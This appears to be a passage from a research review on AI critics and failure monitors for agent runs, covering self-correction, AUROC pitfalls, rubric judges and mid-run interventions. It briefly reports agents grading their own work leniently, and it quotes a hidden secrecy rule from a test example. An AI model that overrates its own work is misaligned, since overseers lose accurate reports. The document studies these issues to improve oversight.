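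A model may also fail to correct an error that it knows enough to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. On average, 14 models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. Words like this are common in the examples used to train reasoning models but almost absent from ordinary training examples.

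This fits other evidence that reasoning models are better at noticing their mistakes. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 was the only model whose accuracy did not drop meaningfully when researchers planted errors in its reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that only reasoning models expressed doubt about their work without a contradiction or failed step to prompt it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) explains the small gains by arguing that another check adds less when a model has already checked its answer.

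Tsui's result also suggests that a model might catch more errors if a harness presented its work as someone else's. But the benefit was modest for errors that models had made naturally. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of those they had previously left uncorrected.

The best results for critique without outside information come from mathematical proofs. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), a model acting as verifier checks a proof step by step and reports errors without trying to fix them. It separates errors that break the argument from steps that need more justification. This method reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), and a later system, Aletheia, applied a similar verification-and-refinement loop to research-level mathematics. These successes don't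 show how much the criticism contributed. Another system, Nomos, achieved top results in the 2025 Putnam competition by generating many proofs, scoring them and combining the results, without revising any proofs in response to feedback.

The most capable model in the tests of simple self-correction was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025. The models of late 2026 may find more of their own errors, but they also start with fewer wrong answers, so changing a smaller number of correct answers to wrong ones is enough to cancel the benefit.

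### What a single answer leaves out

In all these experiments, each answer is independent of the others. If a model makes its answer to one mathematics problem worse by revising it, the next problem is unaffected, and the researcher still has the first version. In a long run, later steps build on a bad revision, so someone who finds the error may have to repair those steps too. The answers also have no effect until someone uses them, so criticism never comes too late, whereas an agent may have sent an email before the critic responds.

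The critic also sees a complete answer. Answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, and the experiments covered only errors that a reviewer could point to in one place. A critic in the middle of a run has to judge unfinished work. If the tennis club's application has no cancellation page, the agent may have overlooked it or may be about to build it. The critic may also need evidence from other files or from much earlier in the run.

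## Tests of how well critics judge long runs

One inexpensive way to test a critic for long runs is to have it judge recorded ones. Researchers collect records of an agent's steps and determine which runs succeeded, usually by running a benchmark's tests on the final result. They then show the critic each record, either whole or cut off after a certain number of steps, and compare its judgement with the known outcome. Because the critic never interrupts the agent, researchers can reuse thousands of recorded runs and give every critic the same evidence. However, this method measures only judgement, and an accurate critic can still lower an agent's success rate when it intervenes.

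### How AUROC works and how it can mislead

Many of these critics give each run a score for how likely it is to fail, and AUROC measures how well the scores rank failed runs above successful ones. Suppose three failed runs have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful runs have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, the failed run has the higher score in five, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half, so a critic that gives every run the same score gets 0.5.

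*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) uses a toy example to show how a predictor of failure can get a high AUROC without any information about the run. Half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent succeeds at easy tasks 90% of the time and at hard ones 10% of the time. The rest is luck, so nothing the agent does during a run predicts the outcome. The predictor gives every hard task a high score and every easy task a low one.

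Suppose nine of ten failed runs are on hard tasks and nine of ten successful runs are on easy ones. Pairing each failure with each success gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure is on a hard task and the success is on an easy one, and the predictor ranks all of these correctly. It gets one pair wrong, and the other 18 are ties, each counted as half a correct ranking. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the predictor can only guess which of two runs at the same task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case with the same numbers. An agent attempted two tasks from Django, a web software project, ten times each, and solved one of them nine times and the other once.

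### Hard tasks, weak models and bad runs

The distinction matters because runs fail for different reasons. Suppose the tennis club's agent fails to connect the booking site to the club's bank. If the bank has never published the necessary instructions, almost any model would fail, and the agent should stop or ask the secretary. If a stronger model could make the connection, the harness should switch to it. If the agent misread one setting in the first hour and built everything on that mistake, it makes sense to start again. Shi and Assunção call this last case a bad run, meaning that the same model solves the task in other attempts.

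If the harness responds to warnings by retrying, warnings based on task difficulty make it retry the wrong runs. In the toy example, 90% of failures are on hard tasks, where a retry succeeds only 10% of the time. The predictor flags those failures and misses the ones on easy tasks, which a retry would fix 90% of the time.

To see whether real predictors have this problem, Shi and Assunção used 3,492 recorded runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had made one attempt at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in real software projects, and 994 of the runs failed. The predictors were text classifiers trained to predict failure from what the agent had written and seen in its first 10, 20 or 40 steps. Shi and Assunção compared them with two scores that use no information from the run. One was the task's difficulty,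 measured as the share of 16 other models that had failed it, and the other was the model's overall failure rate. The table gives the AUROC for the 2,840 runs that were still going at step 20.

| What the score is based on | All pairs of runs | Pairs at the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Which model is running | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Both of these | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| The agent's first 20 steps | 0.63 | 0.61 |

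Difficulty has the most influence on the first column because 99.7% of the pairs compare runs on different tasks. Within the same task, knowing which model was running was more useful than reading what it had done. Adding the predictor's score to difficulty and model identity lowered the overall AUROC by 0.001. Shi and Assunção tried 18 versions of the predictor, and the change was statistically equivalent to zero for all of them.

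The predictors had apparently learned to recognise the models. When two models attempted the same task, the predictors ranked the pair correctly 68% to 69% of the time if only the stronger model succeeded, but 42% of the time if only the weaker one did. A predictor that could tell how a run was going would do better than 50% in both cases.

The case for switching models has a similar weakness. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of the tasks, and 86.8% were solved by at least one model. This ten-point gap doesn't show that a harness would gain by picking the right model for each task, because luck across several attempts would produce a gap at least as large. A second attempt helps even when it comes from a worse model. If one model has a 70% chance of solving each task and another has a 60% chance, at least one of them succeeds 88% of the time, while running the better model twice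 gives 91%.

Retrying had more room to improve results. Shi and Assunção also examined repeated runs by two older Llama models on 522 tasks. Differences between attempts by the same model at the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, while one model being particularly suited to a task accounted for less than 5%. Bad runs are therefore common, but the predictors couldn't identify them.

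These results apply to fairly simple predictors. Most relied on word frequencies, and the most advanced was a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A leading model that reads the same steps and reasons about them might do better. The difficulty score isn't a practical alternative, because it requires the results of 16 other models on the same task, and nobody has those for a new task.

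### Repeated attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the same idea more directly in October 2026, with about 164,000 runs from collections in which models attempted tasks repeatedly. They compared failed and successful runs by the same model at the same task, so neither difficulty nor model identity could help. (The two studies come from the same university and share an author, so they are not fully independent.)

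For three Llama 3 models, predictors that read the run reached a same-task AUROC of 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50. In a third collection with 17 models, the weakest model's failures were fairly predictable, with an AUROC of 0.83, but the AUROCs for the two strongest models were 0.44 and 0.49. The models differ in more than ability, but the pattern suggests that early warnings will become less reliable as agents improve.

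Published monitors did no better early in a run. Before the agent had done anything, one monitor, EarlyEval, reached an AUROC of up to 0.72 across all tasks, which could only reflect differences between the tasks. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC was exactly 0.50 at that point and stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

Some published figures are also too high because the test reveals how long the run will be. Researchers often give a predictor the first quarter of each run, but where that quarter ends depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows while the run is in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a monitor called Automata, which scored 0.63 when given the first quarter and 0.57 when given a fixed number of turns of similar length. Predicting from the run's final length alone scored 0.61.

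They then estimated how accurate a monitor must be to be worth using. They replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks an agent could solve if a monitor stopped some runs early, leaving more tokens for other tasks. In the main collection, stopping runs early helped only once the same-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a larger budget or 0.93 with a smaller one, but the early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55.

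Information about difficulty was much more useful for allocating the token budget. With two million tokens, one model solved 53 tasks when the harness worked through them in turn. It solved 162 when the harness favoured tasks that the model seemed likely to solve with few tokens, based partly on another model's results. With perfect knowledge of the success rates, it would have solved 173.

This comparison suits a company with hundreds of tasks and a limited budget. The tennis club is building only one application, so it gains little from stopping a run to free tokens for something else. A critic whose comments repair a run would also have a different threshold, because stopping a run can save tokens but can't make it succeed.

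### Judging complete runs

A critic has more evidence once the run is over. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to read a complete coding run, explain what happened and decide whether the agent had solved the task. First, GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed runs on the same task and explained what had made the difference. The critic learned from 10,390 examples to write similar explanations, but for one run at a time. It then judged about 109,000 more runs without explanations, in a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the benchmark's tests and penalised the others.

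On 43,445 new runs, the critic's accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. However, 66% of these runs had succeeded, so a critic that always answered "success" would also score 66%. The untrained model nearly did this, catching only 51 of the 14,704 failed runs. The final critic caught 64% of the failures and accepted 85% of the successes. Out of 1,000 such runs, it would flag 217 of the 338 failures and 98 of the 662 successes, so almost a third of its flags would be wrong.

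The critic's accuracy varied between the three sources of tasks. It was 82% on the largest and 62% on the smallest, where always answering "success" would have scored 68%. Hu and Chong left out runs longer than 64,000 tokens and runs where the agent had submitted no code, so the test provides little evidence about the longest runs. The published figures don't compare runs at the same task, so some of the accuracy may again come from recognising hard tasks.

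Critics do better with narrower questions. A developer can write a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and ask the critic about each one instead of asking whether the whole run succeeded. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 such questions about research reports and coding runs. People had labelled each criterion as met or not met. In one example, the criterion was that the agent should not reveal its instructions. A hidden instruction told the agent to keep passwords secret and never mention the rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused but cited the rule. The critic wrongly judged the criterion met because the agent had protected the key.

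The score averages two rates, the share of met criteria that the critic accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, so guessing gives 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding runs with 89.4. The people who labelled the data averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels, so the best models were about as reliable as a trained person. Coding was harder for nearly every model, probably because the relevant evidence was spread over runs that averaged 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for a report. Peng and colleagues removed vague and subjective criteria, so a critic would probably do worse with a hastily written rubric.

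The critics' two main kinds of mistake were accepting a criterion that the agent had only partly met and adding requirements that weren't there. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. The average overlap in the three models' mistakes was low, at 16% on reports and 21% on coding runs. This is encouraging for combining critics from different developers, because extra critics help most when their errors are independent.

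Asking the same critic several times helps less. Accuracy improved over the first three to five votes and then levelled off. Asking about several criteria in one request saves money, but on coding runs every model tested was less accurate when given four or five criteria at once, often by ten points or more.

Critics may be more likely to err when they judge professional work outside software. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared critics' judgements with human ones on 2,464 criteria across 24 investment-banking tasks. The paper's own critic, Gandalf, scored 0.864 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The best existing critic scored 0.852 and cost five times as much to run.

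### Turning step scores into an alarm

A process critic that scores each step still needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is to raise one whenever the score falls below a fixed level, but the chance of a false alarm then grows as the run gets longer. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that limits the share of successful runs that ever trigger an alarm, no matter how many steps they have. The method works with any critic that produces scores, and it needs recorded runs with known outcomes, of which a few hundred were enough in the paper's tests.

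The method uses some of these runs to estimate how much more typical a series of scores is of failed runs than of successful ones. Let *g* be the estimated chance of success given the scores so far, and let *π* be the share of all runs that succeed. The ratio is:

*M* = ((1 − *g*)/*g*) · (*π*/(1 − *π*))

For example, suppose 60% of all runs succeed, but the scores so far suggest that this one has a 20% chance. Then *M* is 4 × 1.5, or 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

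The remaining recorded runs determine how high *M* must be to trigger an alarm. For each successful run, the method finds the highest value *M* reached. To limit false alarms to 10%, it chooses a level that about 90% of these peaks stay below, plus a margin in case the sampled runs had unusually low peaks. Each peak covers a whole run, so the limit accounts for checking *M* at every step. With the margin that Sadhuka and colleagues used, a 10% limit requires at least 49 successful runs, and with fewer the alarm never goes off.

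In one test, agents answered questions that required combining several documents. With the limit set at 40%, the method flagged 78% of the failed runs and 31% of the successful ones. Applying the same limit directly to the critic's scores flagged 84% of the failures but also 60% of the successes.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. If the critic's scores barely predict the outcome, the alarm will miss most failures. The method also assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, so a developer who changes the model or the kind of task needs new data. The limit is an average over all successful runs, so a critic that mostly detects difficulty could stay within a 10% limit and still interrupt a large share of the successful runs at hard tasks. The tests covered only mathematics and question answering, and in one test the method stopped failed runs after an average of 5.5 steps. It is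 unclear how well the method would work in a software build with a thousand steps.

### Work without a clear test

Research plans can't be tested the way code can, but researchers can compare a critic's opinions of them with those of experts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this at Anthropic with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

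The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the models scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. However, the test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

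The experts' opinions are also an uncertain standard. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%, and requiring a clear difference in scores raised it further. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time, both might have judged differently.

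*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) found a similar level of agreement on a related task. Given a research goal and the results so far, eight models chose the same next direction as the human authors 45% to 67.5% of the time. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the human authors' choice as the correct one, so a different choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

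In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, so models' professional work still needs checking. Because Anthropic saw that agents were lenient when they judged their own work, a harness should not let one model both write a report and decide whether it is good enough. A critic from another developer might be stricter, but if it also can't identify what a better report would contain, the harness would need an expert's opinion instead.

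## Experiments with one critic during a run

Two experiments from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether letting a critic interrupt an agent helps. In February, Vasudev and colleagues found that a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 usually made agents worse, in one case by 30 percentage points even with the best settings. In September, *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues) described a critic that raised one agent's resolve rate by 7.9, 4.0 and 8.9 points on three coding benchmarks.

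### Bare warnings and undone actions

Vasudev and colleagues built their critic from a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from recorded runs, each labelled only with whether the run had eventually succeeded, so the critic learned to estimate the chance of failure but not to give the agent a reason. When its estimate passed 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a message that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure. Please reconsider your approach." Each run was limited to 15 steps and three interruptions.

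The experiment covered three agents and three benchmarks. HotPotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, GAIA sets research tasks that need web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld is the simulated household from the team's pilot. The table shows each agent's success rate alone, followed by the range across four versions of the critic. (Each kind of interruption had one version that used the critic's raw estimates and one that corrected them for overconfidence.)

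| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

No version of the critic improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 30 points on GAIA with the best version and 34.5 with the worst. GAIA had only 30 tasks, but the same agent also lost at least 25 points on the 100 HotPotQA questions. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without it. The largest gain there was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more, so Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as a sign that the critic helps rather than a precise estimate of how much.

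They traced all the losses to interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent knew it was Laurie Metcalf, but the critic objected, so the agent started a search. The critic objected to the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. This happened often with MiniMax-M2.1, which left 46.1% of HotPotQA questions unanswered, up from 3.3%.

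A critic with a high AUROC can still raise frequent false alarms. In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own, yet the critic interrupted at least three times on 78 of the questions, so at least 36 of those were questions the agent had answered correctly without it. The interruptions turned seven wrong answers into right ones and eleven right answers into wrong ones. The success rate was 51% with the critic at its usual threshold and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions. The critic's high AUROC may also partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

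Better predictions would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that if the critic interrupted only runs that were going to fail, the three agents would gain 4.0, 4.7 and 7.7 points on HotPotQA, which means that an interruption rescued between 11% and 18% of failing runs. This limit applies when the interruption undoes an action and asks for another. A critic that explained the mistake might rescue more.

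The researchers also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's 0.936, probably because the training data came from just 158 tasks. The larger critics never interrupted an agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done less harm.

The team also tested a longer, more forceful warning, which the agent's own model wrote based on the task and the run so far. When this replaced the standard warning, Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved alone, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The test doesn't show whether specific feedback would help, because the published template for the message doesn't name a fault. It includes an instruction to stop, the predicted chance of failure and a request to think more carefully.

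### How Opera works

Mei and Hu's team, mostly at the software company Salesforce, designed Opera to allow for the critic being wrong. Opera runs as a relay between the agent's harness and model. It can read everything the harness sends and add at most one message, but it can't run commands or tests. If the critic fails to respond, the agent continues.

Opera reviews the run every five turns, or every ten on the longest tasks, starting from the third turn. It also reviews the run immediately if the agent repeats an action three times, fails three times in a row, takes six actions without a successful edit, or tries to finish. The regular reviews can catch mistakes that don't trigger an immediate review, such as confident edits to the wrong file. The immediate reviews can stop an agent that would otherwise keep repeating a failing command until the next regular review.

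At each review, the critic reads the task, a shortened record of the run and its own earlier notes. It can then let the agent continue without comment, which it does in more than two thirds of reviews in almost every setting. If it wants to object, it must choose one of nine diagnoses:

| Stage of the work | Possible diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Searching | The agent has not found the code to change; it is working on the wrong code |
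| Reading | It keeps rereading code when the fix is already clear; it has misread a tool's output |
| Editing | The change breaks a requirement; it is incomplete or includes unrelated edits; its logic is faulty |
| Testing | The agent lacks evidence it needs for its next decision |
| Submitting | It claims to be finished without enough evidence |

The critic writes up the diagnosis in a note, which must cite evidence from the run, locate the problem, and describe the smallest correction and how to check it. The note also sets a criterion for when the problem counts as solved. While a note is open, the critic can improve its advice but can't raise another problem or change the criterion, so the agent doesn't get competing instructions.

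Before the agent sees the critic's notes, simple filters remove any that repeat recent advice or refer to the benchmark's hidden tests. A separate call to the critic's model then audits each remaining note, checking whether the evidence supports the diagnosis and whether the correction is necessary. The audit can accept or reject the note but can't rewrite it. An accepted note is a request to work the correction into the agent's current plan rather than start again. If the agent was trying to finish, the note blocks that attempt.

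Opera then uses fixed rules to check whether the agent tried to follow the advice, and the critic separately judges whether the original problem is gone. A note closes only after a second audit finds visible evidence, such as test output, that the criterion is met.

A repair to the web browser qutebrowser shows that an agent can follow a critic's advice without solving the problem. When an external program couldn't start, the browser was supposed to show a new error message with a hint that the program might not exist. The agent attached the message to the wrong type of error. The critic pointed this out in a note and the agent moved the message, but a test showed that the hint was still missing, so the note stayed open. The critic then worked out that the code was looking for an exact error text, while the operating system put an extra word in front of it. The agent changed the comparison,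 the test output showed the full message, and the note was closed. Without the critic, the agent had failed this task in all three attempts. Mei and colleagues chose this example, and all six cases they describe in detail are successes.

### What Opera achieved

The main test used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. Mei and colleagues compared Opera with four other critics, which they adapted to work in the same position:

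- SWE-PRM reads the last eight steps, checks them against twelve kinds of inefficiency and gives advice unless the run is on track.
- SWE-Search scores the agent's last action from −100 to 100 and comments when the score is negative. Its designers made it for choosing between branches of a search, which this test didn't have.
- LLM-as-verifier scores the work from 1 to 20 when the agent tries to finish or stalls after an edit. If the score is below 14, it tells the agent what is missing.
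- Agentic Rubrics writes up to eight criteria for the task in advance, checks the work at the same late points and reports any required criteria that the agent has not met.

The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks), 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software projects), and DeepSWE (113 long engineering tasks). The table gives the average resolve rate and the standard deviation between runs.

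| Critic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 ± 1.7 | 75.3 ± 1.2 | 32.4 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 77.7 ± 2.5 | 36.6 ± 3.1 |
| SWE-Search | 70.0 ± 4.7 | 77.3 ± 3.8 | 38.6 ± 4.4 |
| LLM-as-verifier | 71.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 2.3 | 38.9 ± 2.3 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 71.9 ± 4.5 | 78.3 ± 3.2 | 39.5 ± 2.8 |
| Opera | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 79.3 ± 3.5 | 41.3 ± 3.1 |

Opera's gains over the unaided agent are well outside the variation between runs on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, but the ranges overlap on SWE-bench Pro. The ranges for Opera and Agentic Rubrics overlap on all three benchmarks, so the table is much better evidence that a critic helps this agent than that Opera is the best critic.

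Agentic Rubrics achieved 75% to 80% of Opera's gain, although it commented only when the agent was trying to finish or had stalled. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preventing the agent from finishing too early. Such a check also carries less risk, because it doesn't interrupt the agent in the middle of its work.

The audits seem to matter more than the list of diagnoses. Without them, Opera's gain fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench and from 8.9 to 4.5 on DeepSWE, but only from 4.0 to 3.0 on SWE-bench Pro. Opera without the audits did about as well as SWE-PRM. When the critic could use only the three editing diagnoses, or only the other six, it kept more than half of its gain on every benchmark. Mei and colleagues removed both audits at once, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from delivering bad notes and how much from closing notes too soon.

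The critic also helped other agents, by varying amounts. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, improved by 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-bench Pro, but solved no DeepSWE tasks with or without the critic. Stronger agents had less room to improve.

With Opera, stronger agents were more likely than weaker ones to succeed on tasks they had never solved alone, but also more likely to fail on tasks they had always solved alone. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether it is right or wrong. Weaker agents can still gain more overall because they have more failed tasks to recover. Better agents are therefore not necessarily safer to interrupt, and a critic's mistakes may do more harm as the agent improves.

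### What explains the disagreement

The agents' success rates don't explain why one critic did harm and the other helped. In the February experiment, agents that solved 57% to 70% of HotPotQA questions without a critic got worse or stayed the same with one. Opera helped an agent that already solved 66% of Terminal-Bench tasks. Under the formula for recovery and disruption, the two critics must have differed in how many runs they recovered or disrupted.

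Opera's net gains equal 23%, 16% and 13% of the runs that failed without it. A perfectly aimed interruption in the February experiment would have rescued 11% to 18%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Opera's net gains understate its recovery rate, since some recoveries only offset its disruptions. Still, the figures are close enough to suggest that much of Opera's advantage comes from disrupting fewer runs that would have succeeded.

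#### Specific advice

The most obvious difference is that Opera tells the agent what is wrong. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called LivePlan. Two versions of LivePlan use fixed rules to detect ten warning signs, such as repeating an action or submitting a change without testing it. When a rule is triggered, one version gives the agent a prepared message about that kind of problem, and the other gives it advice written by a stronger model for its situation. A third version has no rules, and the stronger model reviews the run every five steps. The table shows resolve rates on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

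| Agent | Alone | Prepared message at a warning sign | Tailored advice every five steps | Tailored advice at a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Across the three agents, tailored advice at warning signs rescued 92 runs and spoiled 11. Prepared messages rescued 68 and spoiled 44, while tailored advice every five steps rescued 99 and also spoiled 44. Chance could account for many of the spoiled runs, so these counts are weaker evidence than they appear that a critic should be both specific and selective. Two runs without a critic gave different outcomes on 12% to 20% of the tasks, depending on the agent, which is enough variation to produce 44 apparently spoiled runs. On the tasks where those two runs had the same outcome, prepared messages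 added between 0 and 3.8 points, and tailored advice at warning signs added between 3.4 and 9.9. The evidence for specific advice is therefore stronger than the evidence from the counts of spoiled runs.

The size of the benefit also depends on the harness. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested prepared messages and tailored ones in two harnesses, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. In one harness, the agent solved 24.0% of tasks alone, 25.7% with prepared messages and 35.3% with tailored ones. In the other, it solved 17.0% alone and 24.0% with prepared messages, and tailored messages raised that by less than three points.

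Their own system, Cadence, has a stronger model review the run and either add advice or discard the agent's next action and explain why. When it discarded the proposed action at every review, the agent's resolve rate still rose from 17.0% to 38.0%, so rejecting an action evidently doesn't have to harm a run. The February critic did something similar when it undid an action, but it gave the agent no explanation.

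Vague messages explain the lack of a gain better than they explain a loss of 30 points. Prepared messages did no overall harm in either of these coding experiments, even to MiniMax-M2.5, a later version of the model whose performance collapsed in February. However, the prepared messages named a kind of problem, so they were more informative than the February warning.

Specific advice doesn't always produce a better result. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) ran coding agents 1,350 times on 90 bug fixes, with and without several kinds of help. Agents stuck in an unproductive pattern made a real change of approach after 62% to 91% of justified interventions. Agents responded most to short reminders overall, but they fixed close to the same share of bugs as without help. *Wink* (2026) reports that coding agents recovered from a detected problem in 91% of cases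 with a single intervention. However, a model judged only whether the bad behaviour had stopped, which doesn't show that the tasks succeeded. Opera addresses this gap between responding to advice and solving the task by tracking advice and solution separately.

#### A stronger critic

GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it is also more capable than the agent it advised. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, measured how much the critic's ability matters by giving the same agents different critics. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B solved 8.8% alone and 10.2% with an untrained critic of 4 billion parameters. Training this critic to give correct and clear guidance raised the figure to 14.4%, and with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic it was 26.8%. For another agent, GPT-OSS-120B, the untrained critic lowered the resolve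 rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, and the trained one raised it to 34.8%. (The published figures use the better of two review frequencies for each critic, so they are somewhat favourable.)

A strong critic can also improve results by doing the agent's work. The 26.8% figure came from a version in which Opus gave only general guidance. When Opus could suggest exact commands and code, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the tasks. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks, the agent had copied more than 30% of the lines in its final code from the critic, compared with one task under general guidance. Opera's notes can be similarly specific, and in two of its published cases, the agent ran the critic's command or script unchanged.

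Self-critique helps separate the effect of being reviewed from the effect of a critic's extra knowledge. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B's resolve rate rose by 8.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic and by 6.2 points when the model reviewed itself. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also gained 6.2 points by reviewing itself. A stronger model's knowledge can't explain the gains from self-critique. Opera's filters probably contributed to them, since only about a third of the notes that self-critics proposed reached the agent.

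Self-critique didn't work for every agent. On the two benchmarks where it could solve any tasks, Qwen3.5-9B gained at most 2.7 points from its own critiques, compared with at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agent that can't solve a problem is unlikely to recognise what it is doing wrong. The reviews also used computation that the unaided agent didn't have, which may explain part of the benefit.

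Even a very small critic can help. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the same 0.6-billion-parameter model as the February experiment, but trained it to check each action before it happens and either allow it, explain what to change or pause for a person. The training labels reflected whether an interruption was likely to help, based on what happened next in a recorded run.

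On 50 coding tasks, this critic raised an agent's resolve rate from 30% to 36%, while the same model without training lowered it to 18%. A version with 1.7 billion parameters raised the rate to 44%, turning eight failed runs into successes and one success into a failure. A model of that size using the SWE-PRM method turned one failure into a success and six successes into failures. The 6-point gain is only three runs, but the results suggest that a small critic's training matters more than its size.

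They also found that versions of their larger critic with fewer false alarms but more missed problems did worse. A coding agent can sometimes recognise a false alarm and carry on, but a missed problem lets a bad action go ahead. The HotPotQA agents, however, often abandoned correct answers after a false alarm.

#### Different tasks and timing

The remaining explanation is that the two experiments interrupted very different kinds of work. Many HotPotQA runs end almost at once, and all the damage that Vasudev and colleagues identified came in the first two steps. Opera starts reviewing at turn three, so it would have missed the steps where the February critic did harm. The evidence on timing is mixed, though. When the February team allowed interruptions only after step five, Qwen-3-8B still scored 53%, four points below its unaided rate. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it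 doesn't suggest that late warnings helped.

Coding also produces better evidence of mistakes. A failed test shows the critic and the agent that something is wrong, while an incorrect answer to a trivia question may look like a correct one. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) found that interventions rescued more runs when a failure left visible evidence the agent could act on. But 85% of those cases came from one benchmark, a version of HotPotQA, and the same kind of evidence led to very different rescue rates on other benchmarks.

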